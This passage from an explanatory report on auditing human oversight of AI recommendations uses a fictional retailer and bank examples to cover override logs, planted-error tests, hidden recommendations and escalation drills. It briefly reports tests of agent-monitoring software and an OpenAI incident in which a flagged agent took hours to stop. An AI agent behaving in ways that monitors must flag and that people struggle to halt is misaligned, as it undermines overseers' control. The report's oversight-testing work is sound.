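This gain depends on the estimated costs. If a catch saved only $4,000, the same overrides would have lost $10,000. They break even when a catch saves two and a third times what a mistaken override costs. Larkfield's finance department should therefore estimate both amounts before anybody sees the results, so that nobody can choose figures that favour one side. The calculation also assumes that a buyer who rejected a bad supplier then found a good one, which Larkfield can check against the delivery records.

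At an override rate of 5 percent, the buyers could have gained as much as $500,000, if all 50 overrides had been catches, or lost as much as $100,000, if all had been mistakes. With no overrides, they would have gained and lost nothing, which is worse than their actual result. Larkfield can't tell from the override rate whether to encourage or restrict overrides unless it also knows how many were catches and what each kind of error costs.

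Overrides can be profitable overall even when buyers miss costly errors. The 45 errors that Larkfield's buyers missed cost the firm $450,000. The auditor should read these cases and check whether the buyer could have known about the error. If the warehouse had recorded late deliveries from the same supplier in 20 of them, giving buyers access to the goods-in log might help more than any training course.

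#### Finding the errors that nobody overrode

A real log does not record which recommendations were wrong. Larkfield can examine all 50 overrides, but it would have to sample the 950 acceptances. The assessor should judge each recommendation by the facts available in March, without knowing whether the buyer followed it.

If Larkfield samples 10 percent, the EDPS's example figure, the assessor will read 95 acceptances and find four or five errors on average. But in about nine out of ten such samples, the assessor will find between two and eight. That would put the estimated catch rate between 16 and 43 percent, too wide a range to judge whether the buyers have improved since February. A year's log would give a much better estimate.

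Larkfield can learn more from the same auditing effort by sampling large orders and uncertain recommendations more heavily, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates the total. The EDPS recommends higher sampling rates for high-risk and low-confidence cases. It also warns that sampling happens after the decision has taken effect and that errors outside the sample can remain hidden, so Larkfield can use a sample to measure review but not to replace it.

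An audit should also split the log by what the system recommended. The ICO describes a recruitment process in which a hiring manager weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate loses out because a manager clicked to reject a low score. An average review time of five minutes could combine ten minutes for each person hired with a few seconds for each one rejected. The average in a purchasing log may hide the same difference between suppliers at the top of the list and those at the bottom.

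### What happened to the people who overrode

Larkfield should next match the 50 logged overrides with the purchase orders that went out. If six of the orders still went to the recommended supplier, somebody reversed the buyer's decision, and the auditor should find out who and whether the buyer knew. A buyer whose overrides are often reversed will eventually stop making them.

An override log can show the effects of pay. In March, Larkfield's five buyers each received 200 recommendations and made exactly ten overrides, the 5 percent limit in the pay plan. Only four of the 50 overrides came in the last week of the month, probably because of the limit rather than because the buyers had no more doubts. The average override gained Larkfield $1,600, but a buyer who made an eleventh would have lost her $250 bonus.

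*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its principles of good oversight that, where a firm measures throughput, overriding the AI should not harm an employee's career. To check this, the auditor can read the appraisals of everyone who overrode more often than their colleagues and look for phrases such as "slow to adopt the system". Five buyers are too few for a comparison of average ratings to prove anything, so it is better to read each case and ask who made the decision and why.

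Pressure not to override may also appear in documents unrelated to pay. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to override it, but their handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that advisers rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for errors. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they worried about scrutiny from above.

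An auditor who read only the Polish advisers' formal powers would have concluded that they could refuse, but reading the handbook, the training slides and the managers' emails would have changed that conclusion. At Larkfield, the equivalent evidence might be a weekly message from the purchasing director congratulating the team with the highest acceptance rate.

A record that shows no penalties for overrides does not prove that buyers feel free to disagree, since people may adapt to what they think their employer wants without being penalised. The EDPS cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in which employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness, even when the company had only implied those interests. If nobody has made a controversial override, the auditor also has no case showing how the firm treats people who do.

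An audit can discourage overrides for the same reason the Polish handbook did. The Dutch consultation document warns that monitoring may make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. It suggests that firms check the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for mistaken overrides. Larkfield could tell its buyers in advance what it will examine, keep individual results from the managers who set the buyers' bonuses, and study the errors buyers missed as closely as their mistaken overrides.

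### Outcomes that nobody observes

Larkfield's calculation is easier than most because the example specifies which recommendations were wrong. As with Zara's prices, a real log contains only the outcome of the decision the firm carried out.

For loans, this means that the bank never observes repayment when the officer declines, whatever the model recommended.

| The model recommends | The officer decides | Does the bank see repayment? |
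|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Yes |
| Approve | Decline (override) | No |
| Decline | Approve (override) | Yes |
| Decline | Decline | No |

Suppose a model recommends declining 300 applications. The officers approve 30 of them anyway, and 24 of these borrowers repay. If a loan that would be repaid counts as a wrong "decline", the officers caught 24 errors. To calculate what share of all the errors they caught, the bank must also know how many of the other 270 applicants would have repaid. If none would have, the officers caught every error. If 80 percent would have, the same share as among the approved applicants, there were another 216 errors and the officers caught only 10 percent of the total. The officers presumably chose the safest applicants, so the true figure is probably in between, but the bank can't narrow it down further from the log.

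The bank could approve a few of the declined applications at random. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends a related method to the Dutch tax administration, comparing the cases its tools select with a random sample to see whether the tools select some group too often. Suppose the bank approves 27 of the 270 declined applications and 9 borrowers repay. It would then estimate that about 90 of the 270 would have repaid and that the officers' catch rate was about 21 percent. With so few loans, the true rate could plausibly lie between 15 and 32 percent. If each default costs $3,000, the 18 defaults cost $54,000, less the interest from the borrowers who repaid. The bank can reduce the cost by using small loans, and it must follow the rules on responsible lending.

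If the bank assigns applications to its officers at random, it can instead compare strict officers with lenient ones, which is cheaper. Suppose a strict officer approves 10 of 100 applications that the model wanted to decline, and 8 of the borrowers repay. A lenient colleague approves 20 of 100, and 14 repay. If both approve the safest applicants first, about 6 of the lenient officer's 10 additional borrowers repaid. The bank learns something about applicants whom only the strict officer would decline, but nothing about those whom both would decline.

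Credit agencies can sometimes tell the bank whether a declined applicant repaid another lender, though that loan may have been smaller or had a different interest rate, and these records will omit applicants whom every lender refused. Complaints and objections can also point to wrong refusals, and the Dutch authority advises firms to count and follow up on them. But people complain only if they suspect a mistake and expect complaining to help, so the number of complaints is a poor estimate of the number of errors.

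Unlike the bank, Larkfield can split an order. When a buyer disagrees with the system, she could order half the chairs from the recommended supplier and half from her own choice, then compare the deliveries. Splitting an order may forfeit a volume discount, and a supplier may take more care with a large order than with a small one. For prices, a retailer could block some overrides at random, as Zalando did.

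If all of these methods cost too much, a second expert can reread a sample of refused applications without seeing the decisions. This can reveal that an officer overlooked a document, although the expert may share the officer's misconceptions about who repays. The bank can also plant errors among the recommendations, which avoids the problem of unknown outcomes because the bank decides in advance which recommendations are wrong. If it does neither, it should report the officers' catch rate as between 10 and 100 percent.

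## Auditing with tests: planted errors and hidden recommendations

A firm can plant errors in the AI's recommendations to measure how often reviewers catch them, which its records don't show. Other tests can show what even a complete log leaves out, such as what a reviewer would have decided without the system, or whether a reviewer's refusal to follow a recommendation would have stood if anyone had tried it.

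| Test | What the firm does | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Inserts a recommendation that it knows is wrong | Information, and the incentive to check |
| Planted error with a senior sponsor's name | Shows similar errors with and without the name | Standing and incentive |
| Hidden recommendation | Has the reviewer decide without the system's output | What she knows unaided, and how far the output moves her |
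| Random recommendation | Flips a coin to choose which of two good options to recommend | Real authority |
| Escalation drill | Has a reviewer refuse a real recommendation | Standing |

### False threats in airport X-ray images

Airports have been planting errors in security screening for at least two decades. Their software adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software shows at once whether the threat was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. The pictures also help keep screeners alert, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

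Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who found more planted images were more likely to find the real items. Overall, the screeners found 79 percent of the real items, lower than their score on the planted images.

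One reason may be that some planted images are easy to recognise. In an earlier study, screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10 percent of its images every year. Scores still rose, and the data can't show whether screeners got better at finding threats or learned to recognise the images.

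A firm needs to make some changes to the method before using it on AI recommendations. A screener can stop any bag by pressing a button, and the evidence is in the image in front of her, whereas a buyer may need her manager's approval to refuse a supplier, and the decisive fact may be something she heard on the phone.

### Tests of people who review AI

Regulators have started to suggest such tests. The ICO's *Human review* lists the option of "mystery shopping", in which a firm gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The EDPS checklist includes regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly the operator responds. Neither document reports results.

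In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI developers report how often their staff override deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents. Their organisation, Apollo Research, had already planted failures to test the software that monitors agents at Anthropic and OpenAI. As of November 2026, the researchers knew of no published test of the people who review what this kind of software flags. There also seem to be no published tests of loan officers, recruiters or pricing analysts at ordinary firms.

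Researchers have run planted-error tests outside firms. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score videos on a five-point scale, then showed them an AI's scores, 26 of which the researchers had changed by at least two points. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. Participants disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct scores. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off.

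The type of error mattered even more in a larger experiment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. Participants caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required them to understand the rules for which emissions count. A firm that plants only misplaced decimal points will therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

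Tests cost more than checklists and need people who know how to run them. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) suggest adding a test where a checklist gives no clear answer. Larkfield, the fictional chain of garden shops, already knows from its records that its pay plan discourages overrides, so it should change the plan first and then test whether its buyers catch more errors.

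### Building a wrong recommendation

Planted errors are best based on mistakes that the system has really made. Beck and colleagues copied the kinds of errors that language models had made with similar tables. Each planted error also needs an answer that experts agree on. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their original 34 because the experts' view was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video.

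Larkfield should vary how hard the evidence is to find:

| Where the evidence is | Planted recommendation | What a miss suggests |
|---|---|---|
| In the recommendation | 4,000 chairs for a shop that sells 400 a year | The buyer did not read it |
| On another screen | A supplier that was late with its last five deliveries | She had no time to check, or did not know where to look |
| In a phone call | A supplier that has just told her its factory is closed | She forgot the call, or did not feel free to act on it |

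For the first kind, Larkfield can follow the design in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers of restaurant recommendations. The customer review that reveals the error is always visible, so a lack of information can't explain a failure to catch it. For the third kind, Larkfield can avoid lying to the buyer by waiting until a supplier reports a real problem and then planting a recommendation for that supplier.

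Some of the planted errors should be omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems that review research by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information. People may also miss omissions, which would matter for shortlists. Larkfield could remove the best supplier from a list and see whether the buyer asks why it is missing.

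To find out whether rank discourages refusals, Larkfield could display a random half of the planted errors under the heading "Purchasing director's savings programme", which is true because the director sponsors the system. The other half would carry only the system's name. If buyers catch 60 percent without the heading and 40 percent with it, a lack of information can't explain the gap. Neither Beck and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues varied the sponsor, so Larkfield would have no earlier result to compare with its own.

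A planted recommendation must never take effect. When a buyer accepts one, the purchasing system should hold the order, tell her it was a test and show her the real recommendation. An employee should also check outgoing orders against the list of planted errors every day, in case the hold fails. Larkfield must keep the planted cases out of the data the vendor uses to retrain the model. A shop that posts prices automatically has less time to catch a planted error that gets through, so it should test its staff on a copy of the system, even if they behave less naturally there.

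### How many planted errors a firm needs

Suppose Larkfield plants 20 errors and its buyers catch 12. The catch rate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 percent. Larkfield therefore can't tell whether its buyers catch most errors.

Larkfield could act on a test of 20 planted errors, without running a larger one, if the result is extreme. If the buyers catch none, their true catch rate is probably below 14 percent, because at 14 percent the chance of missing all 20 would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5 percent.

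Comparing two teams takes more planted errors. The table shows how many each team needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| True catch rates | Planted errors per team |
|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 23 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 40% and 60% | 97 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |

If one team catches 12 of 20 planted errors and the other catches 16 of 20, the second team's true catch rate may be anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 48 points higher than the first team's. Both teams should also receive the same mix of easy and hard errors.

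These numbers assume that each error is an independent trial, but results for the same buyer tend to be correlated because some buyers are more careful than others. If each buyer handles 16 errors and the correlation between her results is only 0.05, a team needs about 140 errors instead of 82.

Larkfield's five buyers together receive 1,000 recommendations a month. If Larkfield planted errors in 2 percent of them, it would get 20 results a month. At that rate, comparing errors with and without the director's name would take almost ten months, because the comparison needs 97 of each.

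Judging individual buyers would take far longer. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory training, and reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average. At four planted errors a month, a Larkfield buyer would need more than four years to see 214.

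Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, found that more test images were needed to tell screeners apart once most were finding about nine in ten, because their scores then hardly differed. They also recommend pooling data and allowing for the difficulty of each image. A firm whose reviewers catch nearly every planted error should replace the easiest errors with harder ones.

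Larkfield must also count how many correct recommendations the buyers reject, since a buyer who refused everything would catch every planted error. The airport's data could not provide this figure, because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as a large bottle of water.

A firm should repeat its test when it changes the vendor, the model or the cut-off score, because the old result may not apply to the new system. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) examined people who check matches proposed by face-recognition software. The rate at which they accepted false matches varied almost twofold across four commercial algorithms. Stricter security settings made their task harder, probably because these settings filter out the obvious mismatches and leave the reviewer with the lookalikes.

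### Hiding the recommendation

A bank could hide the credit model's recommendation on 100 randomly chosen applications and show it on another 100. If the officers' decisions match the model's on 70 of the hidden cases and 90 of the others, then seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 9 to 31. The bank still has to find out whether the model was right in the cases where it changed the officers' decisions.

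The hidden cases also show how well the officers decide alone. The EDPS checklist includes periodic tests of operators without the system. If the officers' unaided decisions get worse from year to year, they may be losing the knowledge they need to overrule the system.

Alternatively, the officer can record one decision before she sees the recommendation and another afterwards, which lets the bank calculate relative self-reliance. But after writing "approve", she may stick to that decision more firmly than she usually would, so the bank may underestimate the model's usual influence.

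A second look can also improve a decision without AI. In Dong and colleagues' study, participants' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's unaltered scores. No group scored the videos twice without the AI, so practice may explain part of the gain. The bank can separate the effect of a second look from that of the recommendation by asking for a second decision without a recommendation in a random share of cases.

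The same study shows why a firm should record doubts separately from overrides. Participants often disagreed with a planted score but seldom changed their own, which was usually sensible because their own score stood unless they changed it. But in a bank, an officer's opinion may not count unless she enters an override. If she marks a planted error as doubtful and then accepts it, she had the information but lacked the standing or the incentive to use it.

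### Choosing the recommendation by coin flip

A drawback of hiding a recommendation is that people may work harder without it. A firm can avoid this by always showing a recommendation, chosen at random from equally defensible options. The Anthropic trial used this design for analysts' choices of method.

Suppose Larkfield often has two suppliers with nearly the same price and delivery record, and a coin flip decides which one the system recommends. Buyers choose supplier A 85 percent of the time when the system recommends A, and 25 percent of the time when it recommends B. If nobody chooses a supplier just to oppose the system, the recommendation therefore determines about 60 percent of the choices. The system has real authority over those orders, even though a buyer signs each one.

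This may be harmless, because following the recommendation saves time when two suppliers are equally good. A team that follows the coin flip but catches 90 percent of planted errors is using its time well. But if the buyers also miss most planted errors, Larkfield should stop describing them as a safeguard.

### Escalation drills

In an escalation drill, an auditor asks a reviewer to refuse a real recommendation, and the firm tracks what happens. The drill tests whether the organisation lets her refuse and, unlike a planted error, does not depend on her noticing a problem.

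In a drill at Larkfield, a buyer might refuse the recommended supplier for a $30,000 order at 9:00 a.m. Orders above $20,000 need the category manager's approval for such a change. The manager opens the request at 1:40 p.m., asks for the delivery history and approves the change at 4:10. By then the buyer's preferred supplier has closed its order book for the week. The log would record a successful override, but the drill shows that it took seven hours and that the chairs will arrive a week late.

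The auditor should record who had to agree, how long each person took and what reasons they asked for, then check a week later that the order still names the buyer's supplier.

Timing each step of the response, rather than only how fast somebody notices a problem, can show where the delay is. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the agent took another two and a half hours.

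A drill can also test the rules for settling disputes. The EDPS checklist includes a documented tie-breaker for disagreements between reviewers, or between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence. It also covers whether operators can halt the whole system without reprisal. Larkfield could ask the buyer and the category manager separately who decides if they disagree. If they name different people, the rule does not work in practice.

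The category manager should not know about the drill in advance, or the approval may come unusually quickly. The buyer needs written confirmation that she acted at the auditor's request, and the auditor should explain the drill to everyone involved afterwards. The best order for the drill is one where her alternative is reasonable and a delay would do little damage.

A single failed drill proves that a refusal can fail. Successful drills are weaker evidence, because even if five out of five refusals stand, the true failure rate could be as high as 45 percent. Firms should therefore run some drills when a refusal is most likely to fail, such as on a Friday afternoon or while the manager is on holiday.

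### Objections and safeguards

Tests could harm the people the decisions are about. A bank that planted a wrong "decline" on a real application might turn away a good borrower if the hold failed. It should use invented applicants or altered copies of closed files, in line with the EDPS's condition that planted anomalies must not affect individuals. If it hides recommendations on real applications, it can show them to the officer before the decision becomes final, in time to correct a mistake. To protect suppliers, Larkfield shouldn't ask them to prepare quotes for orders it never intends to place.

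Staff may feel that their employer is trying to trap them. The airport's screeners knew the software was measuring them, and the test still worked. As in the log audit, Larkfield should keep individual results from the managers who set the buyers' bonuses. It should also tell the buyers roughly how often it will plant errors and give each buyer feedback privately.

Tests can also make people check too much. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 answers. Most began by regrading every answer, which they found inefficient and frustrating, and they wanted a clearer idea of their role. Larkfield's buyers might respond to planted errors by rechecking everything, and run out of time for real overrides. The firm should tell buyers which checks it expects and give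 them enough time to do them.

People may become alert only because of the test. Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted errors probably overstate how often people catch errors in ordinary work, and the airport's covert tests support this. In a ten-item task, Beck and colleagues found no clear difference in how many errors people caught in the last seven AI answers, whether the first three were all right or all wrong. This offers some reassurance, but the task was short.

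Larkfield can reduce the problem by planting errors at a low, steady rate all year instead of during an audit week. It can then compare how often buyers catch planted errors with how often they catch the real errors in its log. If they catch 60 percent of planted errors but only 25 percent of real ones, the planted errors are too easy or too conspicuous. The feedback may also mislead people. Airport screeners, for example, may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the software reports that it planted nothing, which is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep using covert tests.

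The law limits what a firm may vary in these tests. If a bank chose recommendations for real borrowers at random, two people with similar files could receive different decisions. The bank might have to justify this under data protection or anti-discrimination law, and testing its staff would be a poor justification for denying someone a loan. A firm should therefore use invented files to test random recommendations about people, though it usually has more freedom to randomize choices between equally good suppliers. In some countries, it must also consult employee representatives before it monitors individual performance. Once the test is over, the firm should label every planted case in its records so that regulators and courts don't mistake an invented refusal for a real one.
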